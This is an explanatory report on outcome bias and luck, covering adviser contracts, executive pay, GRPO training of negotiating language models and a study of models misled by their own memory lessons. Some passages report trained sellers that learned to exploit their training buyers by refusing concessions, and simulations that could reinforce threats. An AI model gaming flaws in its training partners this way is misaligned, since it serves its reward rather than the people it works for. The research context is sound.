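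Selling shares at rising prices also reveals how good the adviser thinks the project is. Suppose the client offers 100 tickets that each pay $100 if the project succeeds. The first ticket costs $1, the second $2, and so on up to $100. An adviser who recommends A thinks each ticket is worth $60, so it makes sense to buy 60 of them:

Recommend A: 60 × $60 − $1,830 = $1,770 expected profit

Recommend B: 10 × $10 − $55 = $45 expected profit

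The adviser recommends A, and the client can infer from the number of tickets that A has about a 60% chance of success. The adviser can't expect to gain by recommending B and buying 60 tickets, since they would cost $1,830 and return $600 on average.

The client doesn't learn how likely B was to succeed. If there are more than two possible outcomes, the client may not learn much about the risks of the recommended option either. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that the adviser can be strictly rewarded for revealing the recommended option's expected value, but nothing else about its outcome. A plan that always gains 5 has the same expected value as one that gains 10 or nothing on a coin toss. If the client paid extra for an accurate description of the possible results, the adviser would have a reason to recommend whichever plan was easier to describe. This limit on what the adviser can be rewarded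 for revealing is a serious problem for a government that wants to know the chance of a disaster as well as the average result.

A client can sometimes use a second adviser to forecast the result. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, one expert recommends an action and is paid in proportion to its result, while another forecasts that result and receives a Brier score. This works because the client has already accepted the first expert's recommendation, so the forecaster can't change which action the client takes.

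A client with several advisers must not let any of them profit from failure. Suppose an adviser could sell the client ten of the $100 tickets at $50 each. The adviser would collect $500 and expect to pay out $600 if the client took A but only $100 if the client took B, so the adviser would want the client to take B. Ordinary prediction markets allow this kind of bet, which is useful there because the traders can't influence the event.

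Oesterheld and Conitzer also found that the client can't in general pay advisers according to how much they changed the client's mind. An adviser who confirms the existing plan may earn as much as one who prevents a bad mistake. They suggest basing the number of shares on the likely value of the adviser's information, which the client must estimate before anyone hears it.

These results assume that the adviser wants the highest average pay, has no other interest in the decision and already has the relevant information. Real advisers may break all three assumptions. An adviser who dislikes risk may still prefer a safe plan with a lower average. One who hopes to run the project may recommend it for that reason. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes compensating experts for what they lose when the client makes a choice they like less, but it assumes that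 the choice doesn't affect the event being forecast, so it doesn't cover most strategic advice. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study experts who must spend money or effort to get information, and whose clients never find out how much they spent.

Shares also remove none of the luck from the adviser's pay. The adviser who recommended A and bought 60 tickets gains $4,170 if the project succeeds and loses $1,830 if it fails, though the advice is the same in both cases. Halving the value and price of every ticket would halve this $6,000 difference, but also the reward for recommending A instead of B. The client needs more information to reduce the luck without weakening the incentive.

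### Subtracting luck that can be measured

Under the *informativeness principle*, which economists associate with Bengt Holmström, pay should depend on any signal that helps to reveal what the person did, such as how hard they worked. The price of oil alone reveals nothing about an oil executive's effort. But it belongs in the pay formula because subtracting its effect from the company's profits makes those profits a better guide to the executive's contribution.

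Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, describe a simple version:

Performance = executive's contribution + effect of measurable luck + other luck

Pay = fixed amount + share × (performance − effect of measurable luck)

According to Holmström's 1979 work, tying pay to observable luck can't improve incentives and only makes the contract riskier. Executives who dislike risk will then demand higher average pay, so shareholders spend more for no benefit.

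If nobody can measure the shared luck directly, the results of other people facing the same conditions can stand in for it. Suppose that a recession or a boom shifts every adviser's result with a standard deviation of 3, and that each adviser also has separate luck with a standard deviation of 4. The luck left in an adviser's pay is:

No adjustment: √(3² + 4²) = 5.0

After subtracting the average of ten peers: √(4² + 4²/10) ≈ 4.2

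After subtracting the result of one peer: √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7

Subtracting the average result of ten peers removes most of the shared luck. Subtracting all of a single peer's result makes the pay noisier, because it adds that peer's own good or bad luck. Subtracting only 36% of that result brings the standard deviation down to about 4.7.

Paying advisers for the difference between their results and their peers' average doesn't encourage gambling the way a prize for the best performer does. But advisers might gain by making their peers do worse, and cautious advisers might copy everyone else's recommendations to keep their results close to the average. Peers must also have similar cases, or the comparison will reward whoever got the easy ones.

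### Are chief executives paid for luck?

Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether companies filter out luck in this way. They began with about 50 of the largest American oil companies between 1977 and 1994. These companies' profits depended heavily on the price of crude oil, which no American chief executive controlled. At the end of 1985, for example, the price fell sharply after Saudi Arabia decided to produce more.

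The researchers first estimated how much of each company's performance the oil price could explain, then checked how executives' pay responded to that part alone. If boards filtered out luck, pay wouldn't respond to it. A 1% rise in shareholder wealth went with a 0.38% rise in pay in general, and with a 0.35% rise when the oil price caused the gain. For an executive earning $1 million, a 10% gain in shareholder wealth due only to the oil price would add about $34,000 to pay.

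They repeated the test on 792 large corporations between 1984 and 1991, using exchange-rate changes and the performance of other companies in the same industry as measures of luck. The table shows how much total pay rose for each 1% gain in shareholder wealth.

| Measure of luck | Any gain | Gain due to luck |
|---|---|---|
| Oil price | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Exchange rates | 0.31% | 0.57% |
| Rest of the industry | 0.25% | 0.29% |

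The estimates for luck are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the oil result runs from about 0.02% to 0.68%, so complete filtering is unlikely, but substantial partial filtering is possible. The interval for the industry result includes zero. The evidence is stronger when Bertrand and Mullainathan measure performance by accounting profits. A rise of one percentage point in the return on assets was associated with 2.1% higher pay in general and 4.0% higher pay when the whole industry had done well. The interval for the 4.0% figure is well above zero.

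Boards could have offset this luck by adjusting salaries and bonuses, which they set at their discretion, but those payments rose with luck too. The directors knew the price of oil, just as the players in the die-roll experiment knew how the die had landed. The directors may have made the same mistake as the players, but several other explanations are possible.

One explanation for pay for luck is that boards have to match outside offers. If an oil boom makes oil executives more valuable to other companies, a board may need to raise their pay to keep them. The raise would then be a reasonable response to the market, even though it does nothing for incentives. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence of this. Executives did not change jobs significantly more often when their industry was doing well. Pay for luck was lowest in the industries with the most turnover when performance was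 measured by accounting returns, and it showed no clear pattern when performance was measured by shareholder wealth. Bertrand and Mullainathan concede that the threat of leaving could raise pay even if few executives leave.

Amore and Schwenen report in *The Value of Luck in the Labor Market for CEOs* that luck makes chief executives more likely to move to a new company, where they earn more than before and more than their new peers. A board that knows its executive was lucky may therefore still have to pay for the luck, because another company might mistake it for skill. The new employers tend to be companies that few analysts follow and that face less competition, which suggests that companies are more likely to make this mistake when they face little scrutiny.

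Paying for luck can also make sense if good luck makes it easier for a company to pay the bonuses it has promised. *Should companies reward CEOs for being lucky?* points out that many bonuses are discretionary, so an executive has to trust the board to pay them. Another defence is that boards want executives to foresee changes in the oil price and prepare for them. That would justify paying more to those who prepared better, but Bertrand and Mullainathan found that executives whose response was only average also got a raise.

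Bertrand and Mullainathan favour an explanation they call *skimming*. Some executives effectively set their own pay, and they take more when the company is doing well because shareholders are then less likely to object. In support of this, each additional large shareholder on the board reduced pay for luck by 23 to 33%. If boards were only matching outside offers, they would have to do so whoever their members were. But large shareholders may also look more carefully at why profits rose, so the finding could mean that other boards are careless, not that executives control them. Even after a reduction of a third, most of the pay for luck remained. The data are also more than 30 years old, and companies may have changed how they set pay since then.

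Bertrand and Mullainathan compared changes in oil prices and executives' pay over 17 years. The two moved in the same direction in 12 of those years, and in the other five, average pay rose although the oil price fell. This suggests that boards excused bad luck more readily than they discounted good luck, though pay was also rising generally at the time. A client who adjusts for luck only after seeing the result may treat an adviser the same way. It would be safer to agree beforehand which outside events will count as luck and how much each will raise or lower the pay.

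## What does a language model learn when it is rewarded for results?

A language model trained on results tends to learn whichever choices get the highest reward on average in its training tasks, even though the wrong choice often succeeds by luck. This requires the model to make the better choice often enough during training, and the luck to vary between attempts. Simulated negotiations can meet both conditions, because a developer can run thousands of them. Policy advice usually doesn't meet the second, because each historical case has only one result, however many recommendations the model writes.

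### Several attempts at one task

A common way to train language models on results is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt at a task relative to the same model's other attempts at it. This resembles paying advisers according to how they perform relative to their peers.

The model first makes several attempts, say four negotiations with the same seller over the same product. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A program then gives each attempt a reward, averages the four rewards to get the group baseline, and subtracts it:

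Remainder = reward for this attempt − average reward of the group

Finally, the program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. What the model wrote in attempts with a positive remainder becomes more likely, and what it wrote in attempts with a negative remainder becomes less likely. A larger remainder gives a stronger push. The program repeats this with other tasks, usually many at a time. (An agent can also learn from results by writing lessons into a memory, which leaves its parameters unchanged.)

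Suppose the seller is generous and the four attempts earn 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8. The baseline is 0.8, so the remainders are +0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0. If a stubborn seller made every attempt worth 0.6 less, the rewards would be 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The baseline would fall to 0.2 and the remainders would stay the same. The model therefore gets no credit or blame for how generous the seller is.

The baseline doesn't remove luck that affects only one attempt. The seller in these simulations is often another language model that also picks its words partly at random, so the same offer can succeed in one attempt and fail in another. If the 0.9 came from an unusually agreeable reply, training still makes everything the model wrote in that attempt more likely, including any mistakes. GRPO has no equivalent of AIVAT, which subtracts this kind of luck from poker results.

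### When the unsound move wins

Suppose a model can make a sound move, which wins 60% of the time, or an unsound one, which wins 40% of the time. A win earns 1, a loss earns 0, and a group contains one attempt of each kind. Then:

Only the sound move wins: 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%

Only the unsound move wins: 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%

Both win or both lose: 48%

When both attempts get the same result, both remainders are zero and the pair teaches nothing. When the results differ, the unsound move is the winner in 16 of 52 cases, or about 31%, and training makes it more likely. But the average push on the sound move is still positive:

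0.36 × 0.5 − 0.16 × 0.5 = +0.10

The average push on the unsound move is −0.10. So the reward here is a noisy measure rather than a biased one, and independent attempts gradually correct its mistakes:

| Attempts at each move | Sound move has more wins | Level | Unsound move has more wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| 10 | 76% | 12% | 13% |
| 50 | 97% | 1% | 2% |

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses GRPO with unreliable rewards and finds that the direction of learning depends on a quantity called Youden's index:

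J = 1 − share of good attempts that go unrewarded − share of bad attempts that earn a reward

If J is positive, training moves the model towards the better answer. If J is zero, training doesn't push the model either way on average, and if J is negative, the model learns the wrong answer. If sound moves count as good attempts, J in this example is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. When half the attempts are sound, the push towards sound moves is a fifth as strong as it would be if sound moves always won and unsound ones always lost.

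Developers can restore the strength of the training signal if they know the grader's error rates. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) trained a model on maths problems with a grader set to reward 10% of wrong answers and reject 20% of right ones. Correcting for these rates brought the results close to those from error-free rewards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) reports that a similar correction raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points in maths and 1.5 in programming.

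Applied to the sound and unsound moves, the first paper's formula gives:

Corrected reward = (reward − 0.4) / 0.2

A win now counts as 3 and a loss as −2. Sound moves average 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1 and unsound ones average 0, as they would with a perfect grader. But the gap between a lucky and an unlucky result has grown from 1 to 5, so the correction amplifies the luck as much as the signal and doesn't reduce the number of attempts needed to tell the two moves apart.

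*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that these corrections also assume that errors are independent and that developers can estimate how common they are. The paper disputes the view that this kind of training tolerates noise well. It attributes one earlier finding to correct answers mixed into the data that was supposed to be wrong. With truly noisy data, it finds that more elaborate versions of GRPO do no better than the basic one.

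More attempts help only if luck affects each one independently. If a simulated seller gives in to threats that a real seller would resist, every attempt that uses a threat benefits from the same flaw, and further training reinforces the model's use of threats. More attempts also can't show whether a move works if the model has stopped trying it.

GRPO can introduce an error when rewards vary in size, because the standard version divides each remainder by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the earlier example, the safe plan yields 1, while the risky plan yields 3 in 40% of cases and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1.2. With one attempt at each plan, subtracting the baseline pushes the model towards the risky plan on average. But the division makes a two-point win count the same as a one-point win. The safe plan wins 60% of these comparisons, so the average push now favours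 it. With four attempts at each plan, the average push favours the risky plan again, but only slightly. Some researchers leave out the division.

### Learning to bargain

Price negotiation suits this kind of training because a program can calculate how good a deal was. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters to bargain over Amazon products against an untrained copy of the same model. The buyer has a private budget B, the seller has a private cost C, and a deal at price P earns the buyer:

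Reward = (B − P) / |B − C|

The researchers clip this value to between −1 and 1. Walking away or running out of turns scores 0, while bidding over budget or breaking the required format scores −1.

In one test, the buyer has $56 to spend on a cologne that cost the seller $23.24. Before training, the model opened at $50 and then agreed to pay $56, which scores 0, the same as walking away. After training, it opened at $10 and settled at $30:

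(56 − 30) / (56 − 23.24) = 0.79

When the seller's cost is above the buyer's budget, the buyer should walk away. Under the formula, any deal then scores −1 or lower before clipping and exactly −1 after it, however much the buyer overpays. Walking away scores 0, and the group baseline turns that 0 into useful feedback. If six of eight attempts walk away and two overpay, the baseline is −0.25, and walking away gets a remainder of +0.25. If a deal is possible and the other attempts make good bargains, walking away gets a negative remainder.

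Each training step consisted of 512 negotiations, eight for each of 64 products. In the first 12 steps, the buyer learned to open with much lower offers. Between steps 12 and 20, its offers were so low that the seller kept refusing. Deals were rarer than at any other time in training, and the average reward stopped rising because failed negotiations, which earned zero, offset a few very good bargains. From step 20 to step 30, the buyer raised its offers and deals recovered. After that it lowered its offers again, but about 90% of possible deals still went through. The researchers credit this to better persuasion.

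The group baseline may help explain why the deadlock lasted. Suppose all eight attempts open with the same greedy offer, seven fail, and one earns 0.9. The baseline is about 0.11. Subtracting it leaves +0.79 for the lucky attempt and −0.11 for each of the others, so their effects on the greedy offer cancel out. The offer becomes less likely only when some attempts in the group open more moderately and do better.

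In this phase, the buyer may simply have lowered its offers too far, since lower offers did get better results at first. The study doesn't show that a few lucky bargains misled the model.

On 128 products it had not trained on, the buyer averaged 0.77, compared with 0.01 before training and 0.40 for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning. Against GPT-5.4 as the seller, it averaged 0.41 and reached a deal 75% of the time. GPT-5.4 as the buyer reached a deal 91% of the time but averaged only 0.18. The trained buyer failed more often but got better bargains, which is a sensible trade if a failure means only a missed deal.

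How much a failure costs is up to the developer. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained sellers to agree contracts with seven to ten terms. A deal scores between 0 and 1, depending on how good it is for the seller, and failing to agree scores −0.3. Suppose a seller can accept an offer worth 0.4 or hold out for one worth 0.8, with a chance p of getting it. If failure scores 0, holding out pays when p is above 50%. With the penalty, it pays only if:

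0.8p − 0.3(1 − p) > 0.4

This requires p to be above 64%. The penalty also makes the worst possible deal better than no deal, so these sellers could not learn when it is wise to walk away.

Tabacof and Joglekar used four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model. With the same training settings for each, the average score rose by:

| Parameters | Gain from training |
|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 0.001 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.023 |
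| 12 billion | 0.063 |
| 31 billion | 0.078 |

The gain for the smallest model was indistinguishable from zero. Tripling the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, raised the 4.5-billion model's gain to 0.089, so small models may be able to learn with different settings. The two largest sellers improved mainly at the buyers' expense. Under the shared settings, the buyers lost about nine-tenths as much as the sellers gained.

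The test removes a good deal of luck by giving every seller the same 1,152 negotiations. Tabacof and Joglekar made these from 64 random seeds, using each seed for nine kinds of contract and two buyers. The 18 negotiations from one seed may have related results, so the researchers treated them as a single cluster when calculating uncertainty, which leaves 64 independent clusters. They trained each seller only once, so their margins of error don't account for luck in training.

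More attempts can't fix a seller that learns to exploit the buyers it trains against, as another of their sellers seems to have done. They trained the smallest model at ten times the original learning rate, and its average score rose by 0.050. Its score rose by 0.112 against one test buyer, GPT-5.6-Terra, but fell by 0.012 against the other, Claude Sonnet 5, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Both buyers in its training were GPT models. In negotiations that ended without a deal, it kept making counteroffers without conceding anything. Tabacof and Joglekar conclude that the seller had learned to exploit its training buyers, though with only one test buyer from each company they can't be sure that the model family made the difference. Training for longer against the same buyers would probably have reinforced the habit.

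A third study, *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), is by many of the researchers who trained the Amazon buyer. It adds the problem of choosing whom to bargain with. A seller has seven messages to divide among three buyers with hidden budgets. The reward is the share of the gap between cost and list price that the seller captures, up to a maximum of 1. The seller scores 0 for no deal and −1 for selling below cost or breaking another rule.

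The seller first learned to avoid the penalty. The share of negotiations in which it broke the cost limit fell from about 25% to 0.5% in 12 steps. Over the next 18 steps it closed more deals, but at prices close to cost and with whichever buyer was nearest to agreeing. It then learned to look for the buyer with the largest budget, whose share of its deals rose from 56% at step 30 to about 97% by step 60. In the final test that share was 99.5%, compared with 38% for GPT-5.1 with high reasoning.

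When the researchers changed the market, the figure fell to 71%. The seller now faced five buyers whose budgets could be from 40% to 115% of the list price, and whose opening offers were no longer restricted. It still earned the highest average reward, 0.54 against 0.40 for GPT-5.1. In the training market, exactly one buyer could afford the list price, so insisting on that price was a good way to find the richest one. In the new market, there was about a one-in-three chance that none of the five could afford it. The seller had probably learned both a tactic that suited its training market and some more general skill.

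These three studies measure whether average results improve. None directly tests outcome bias, because none measures what happens to a sound move after it fails or to an unsound one after it succeeds. To test that, researchers need tasks in which they know how good each move is, regardless of its result.

### A key that may not work

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) built a puzzle in which a player with a key and a hammer must open a locked chest. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never works. In 5% of games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. A player whose key fails can't tell whether the lock has changed or the key failed by chance.

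After one failure, the chance that the lock has changed is 21%, and after two it is 57%. With one try left after two failures:

Hammer: 57% chance of success

Key: 0.43 × 0.80 ≈ 35% chance of success

These odds are close to those of the sound and unsound moves. After only one failure, the key is still better, with a 63% chance compared with 21%.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on games by a player whose probability of switching to the hammer matched the probability that the lock had changed. They then used GRPO to reward the models for getting out of the room. After two failures of the key, the models' preference for the hammer rose from 56% to 77%. After one failure, it fell from 22% to 10%. The wrong tool must have worked by luck many times during training, yet the models moved towards the better tool in both situations. This is good evidence that rewarding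 results doesn't have to teach a model to favour choices that succeeded by luck.

Before this training, the models' preference for the hammer closely matched the probability that the lock had changed, but afterwards it no longer did. Rewarding a model for opening the chest doesn't reward it for keeping its probabilities accurate, just as paying an adviser a share of the profits doesn't reward the adviser for describing all the risks.

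The results were much worse when the models seldom tried the hammer at the right moment. In some versions, the switch appeared in at most one in 232 decisions after two failures in the original games, and the models didn't learn to switch in any of 90 training runs. The key still worked in most games, so training kept rewarding it, and the hammer's small probability fell by a quarter to a half. The models moved away from the better option because it hardly ever had a chance to succeed, whereas the hot stove effect results from early failures.

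When the switch was uncommon but not too rare, chance decided whether a run learned it. Across all levels of rarity, 138 of 210 runs learned to switch for none of the nine obstacles in the test, 53 learned it for all nine, and only 19 learned it for some. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict the odds that a run would learn to switch by estimating how many groups would contain at least one attempt that switched and won. One run in ten learned to switch with about 10 such groups, half did with 35, and nine in ten did with 80.

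More training can therefore help. With four to eight times as many attempts, the model learned a switch in 15 of 20 runs, up from none. Larger groups lowered the success rate when the total number of attempts stayed the same. Nine of ten runs succeeded with groups of four, but only one of ten with groups of 256, because the model learns little from a second winning attempt in a group that it didn't learn from the first.

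Suppose an unusual but excellent negotiating tactic appears and succeeds in one of every 1,000 negotiations. About 0.8% of groups of eight negotiations would include such a success, so it would take about 4,400 groups, or 35,000 negotiations, to produce 35 of those groups on average. That is slightly more than the 30,720 negotiations in the first 60 steps of the Amazon buyer's training. The figure of 35 comes from one puzzle and models with at most 85 million parameters, so it may be quite different for a real negotiator. But a trained model could lack a good tactic simply because the tactic rarely came up.

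### Rewards by coin toss

Chance can also change a model when the rewards contain no information. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the language model OLMo-2 on arithmetic problems and rewarded its answers at random. They proved that the model can't learn from such rewards which answers are correct.

One version of the model started with 13.5% of its answers correct and gained an average of 26.8 percentage points across eight runs. Four of the runs ended between 59% and 77.5%, so the other four averaged at most about 17%. The researchers repeated this with versions of OLMo-2 saved at 12 times during the same stage of its development. The average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three versions.

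With random rewards J is zero, so the average push has no direction, but each run still gets its own series of accidental pushes. Some of these may strengthen useful habits the model already has. Mao and colleagues tested this by replacing the arithmetic questions with random fragments of text. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, one run rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. No run got above 23% when they also removed the instruction. The instruction apparently prompted behaviour that random rewards could reinforce, although they say the model may only have learned to produce its answers more reliably.

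Accurate rewards still matter a great deal. An earlier version of OLMo-2 gained an average of 79.5 points with correct rewards and 4.3 with random ones.

A model that scores higher after training on results hasn't necessarily learned which choices were good. In a negotiation study, researchers could check by training a second copy with random rewards. They could also train several copies with the real rewards, since a single run may succeed by luck.

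### Advice on decisions that happen once

GRPO needs a result for every attempt. A model can write eight recommendations for the Cuban missile crisis, but we know only how the blockade ended.

A developer might reward every recommendation that matches a decision that turned out well. Suppose five of the eight attempts recommend a blockade and earn 1, while three recommend an air strike and earn 0. The baseline is 0.625, so the blockade gets a remainder of +0.375 and the air strike gets −0.625, although nobody knows how an air strike would have turned out. The baseline doesn't remove the luck of October 1962, because that luck benefits only the five attempts that chose the blockade. Even with 10,000 attempts, the rewards would still depend on a single historical result.

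Forecasts avoid part of this problem, because the same event can be used to score every attempt. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and the model forecasts 60% in one attempt and 90% in another. If the event happens, the overconfident forecast gets the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.16, and training favours it. The 60% forecast still scores better on average, at 0.24 against 0.33, but training rewards overconfidence on six out of ten such questions. Only training on more questions can correct this, because further attempts at the same question are all scored against the same outcome.

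There are few cases of major policy decisions. If the historical record contains ten independent uses of a sound policy and ten of an unsound one, with success rates of 60% and 40%, there is a 13% chance that the unsound policy has the better record. If it does, a developer could train a model on those 20 cases thousands of times without correcting the mistake. Corrections for noise also help little, because nobody knows how often sound policies fail, and real cases are rarely independent.

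Simulations can give every recommendation its own result. They can also include disasters missing from the historical record, though only as often as the designers assume they happen. Averaging over many runs evens out luck, but it doesn't correct errors in the simulation. A model might learn to recommend threats because the simulated government always backs down, much as one of Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers learned to refuse concessions to buyers from one model family.

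Some policy decisions do recur, such as which tax returns to audit or which reminder letter to send. An agency can try different options on thousands of similar cases and observe the result of each. Training a model on those results would be much closer to training a negotiator, as long as the results measure what the agency wants and arrive before conditions change.

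## Do language models themselves judge by results?

Some language models change what they do next because of a chance result, mostly after writing themselves a lesson about a failure. There is much less evidence on whether models rate the same decision higher when it turns out well, the effect Baron and Hershey tested for in people.

Outcome bias in language models matters because developers increasingly use them to grade other models' work, and the grades can become rewards in training. A biased grader makes grades depend on luck, which process grading is meant to prevent. Suppose a grader should give a sound recommendation 0.7 and an unsound one 0.6, but adds 0.3 to either if it turned out well. An unsound recommendation that succeeds then gets 0.9, more than the 0.7 given to a sound one that fails. If sound and unsound recommendations succeed as often as the corresponding moves in the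 earlier example, the grader scores the unsound one higher in 16% of pairs.

Agents built on language models also write down lessons from past runs and read them before later ones. If an agent blames a sound choice for a result caused by bad luck, that lesson can affect its later decisions without any further training.

### A lesson from bad luck

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested 11 current models for outcome bias on 256 synthetic office tasks, such as exporting sales records or sending invoices. Each task has two tools that do the same job at the same cost. A log records how often each tool worked in its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool succeeded 80 to 93% of the time and the worse one 50 to 70%.

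Nakayashiki built every task so that the better tool would stay better whatever happened in the next run. In a sample task, the better tool had worked in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, too little to justify switching.

In the first stage of the experiment, a model read an account of an earlier run in which an agent had picked one of the tools and then succeeded or failed. Nakayashiki had assigned the result, so it gave no new information about the tool. The model wrote a lesson from the run, following instructions released with ReasoningBank, a memory system for agents. In the second stage, a fresh session of the same model read the log, the result of the earlier run and one saved note, then named the tool it would use first in a new run.

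After the better tool failed by chance, models that read a lesson written from that failure chose the worse tool in 11.6% of new runs. The rate was 0.4% both for models that read an irrelevant note and for models that read a lesson written from a success. All of the models had the same log and information about the same failure, so the failure alone had little effect on their choices.

The lesson alone may not have changed the models' choices either. When the same lesson came with a report that the better tool had just succeeded, models chose the worse tool in only 0.2% of runs. Nakayashiki did not test a note that only restated the failure, so the experiment can't show whether the lesson's advice mattered or a second mention of the failure would have been enough.

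Some lessons were sensible advice that the next session misapplied. For example, Qwen 3.8 Max recommended switching to the other backup tool in the same run if the first one failed, and the next session used this as a reason to start a new run with the worse tool. Grok 4.7 came closer to outcome bias when it criticised the sound reasoning behind the original choice and called past success rates a "weak tie-break". In another task, Claude Opus 5.5 instead wrote that the choice was sound and that about one run in eight would fail anyway. Nobody asked the models to rate the original decision, so their choices don't show how many of them thought that decision was bad.

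Lucky successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool happened to work, models chose it again in 0.4% of runs with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. The log probably helped them avoid it, since it still showed that the other tool was better. The instructions may also have contributed to the difference between successes and failures. After a failure, the writer had to work out why the run had failed and how to prevent it, which implies that something was wrong with the run.

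This resembles the hot stove effect, except that these models had the information that would correct them in front of them.

### When a failure might mean something

A failure can be a reason to switch if it suggests that the tool has broken. To allow for this, Nakayashiki stated in half of the tasks that there had been no outages and that failures were independent. The other half gave only the success rates.

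Nakayashiki measured the effect of a lesson by how much more often its readers chose the worse tool after a failure than after a success, minus the same difference for readers of an irrelevant note. For all tasks together:

Effect = (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

The effect was 4.2 points where the record included a statement that failures were independent and 18.1 points where it didn't. The two halves used different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive, but most of the effect clearly came from cases where a reader could suspect a fault.

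A small calculation shows how strong that suspicion would have to be. Suppose that the better tool works 84% of the time unless it has broken down, in which case it always fails, and that the worse tool works 60% of the time. Switching is right if the chance of a breakdown is above 1 − 0.60/0.84, or about 29%. A reader who gave a breakdown a 6% chance before the last run would just reach that point after seeing it fail:

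P(broken, after a failure) = 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.16) ≈ 29%

A 6% chance is high for a tool that, according to the log, had been stable for months. If a lasting breakdown occurred once in 240 runs, its probability would be 0.4% before the failure and about 2.5% after it. So the failure is some evidence of a lasting breakdown, but too little here to justify switching. One failure was also not enough to justify switching in the puzzle with the key and the hammer, which had a similar structure.

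Another defence of the readers is that they knew only that their notes came from earlier runs. They might have thought the lesson's writer had seen something the log didn't show, whereas an ideal reader would know that the lesson added nothing.

In tasks where failures were recorded as independent, the models had no good reason to suspect a fault, so the 4.2-point effect there is much better evidence of a mistake than the 11.2-point average.

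### Changing the instructions

Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. The first added three sentences telling the writer to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known before the result, and to recommend a different action only if it wasn't. The second used the same instruction after successes as after failures, and told the writer to say so if nothing needed to change. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after the better one had failed by chance.

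| Model | Irrelevant note | Lesson, original instructions | Lesson, judging the decision | Lesson, same instruction for every result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
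| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| Average | 0.4% | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

The models varied widely around the average. Three never chose the worse tool after a failure, while Qwen 3.8 Max did so in almost two-fifths of cases. Chance clearly affected the next choice for six models by Nakayashiki's statistical criteria, but the increases for GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 were too small to meet them. Each model read only its own lessons, so the differences between models could come from how they wrote the lessons or how they read them.

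Telling the writer to judge the decision clearly helped three of the six affected models, and the single instruction helped five. Neither change helped Mistral Large 4. The single instruction changed two things at once, so it's unclear which mattered, but the size of the improvement suggests that much of the original effect came from the instructions. Nakayashiki tested both changes only with uninformative failures, and an agent that learns to ignore those might also ignore signs that a tool really has broken.

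Nakayashiki gave some models a note with an unexplained instruction to use the worse tool. Kimi K3 never obeyed it, and Grok 4.7 chose the worse tool in only four of 1,024 cases. But lessons they had written themselves misled both models. Testing an agent's memory only with planted instructions would have missed this problem.

The direct harm from the effect is modest. In the sample task, an 11.2-point rise in use of the worse tool would lower the next run's success rate by about 2.7 points. For Qwen 3.8 Max, the drop would be about 8 points. The drop could be larger or smaller for agents that collect many lessons over months, because each reader in the experiment saw one lesson, once, and never ran the tool it chose.

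Nakayashiki published the hypotheses and planned analysis before the main experiment and released the full records, which makes the central finding more credible. But the paper has a single author, no outside human has reviewed it, and nobody has repeated the experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 did much of the design and analysis, and GPT-6.1 Sol criticised the work, although both were among the models tested and neither made any errors in the table. A fixed rule scored the answers, which limits the scope for favouritism, but another team should repeat the experiment with less artificial tasks.

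### Hindsight and recent results

Older work is more directly about judgment. Nakayashiki cites a 2024 paper by Almeida and colleagues, *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' moral and legal reasoning*, which repeated a human study of hindsight in judgments of legal responsibility. The models showed much larger hindsight effects than people did. This could matter a great deal in negligence cases, where a judge must decide what the defendant could have foreseen. But a version of the paper was public in August 2023, so its results are probably a poor guide to the models of 2026.

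Hindsight effects have persisted since then. Nakayashiki reports that Matsuura and colleagues found in 2026 that models' judgments shifted when the input included a patient's complete clinical timeline. Some of that shift may be legitimate, since later symptoms are evidence of the patient's earlier condition. It becomes hindsight bias when the task is to estimate what a doctor could have known at the time.

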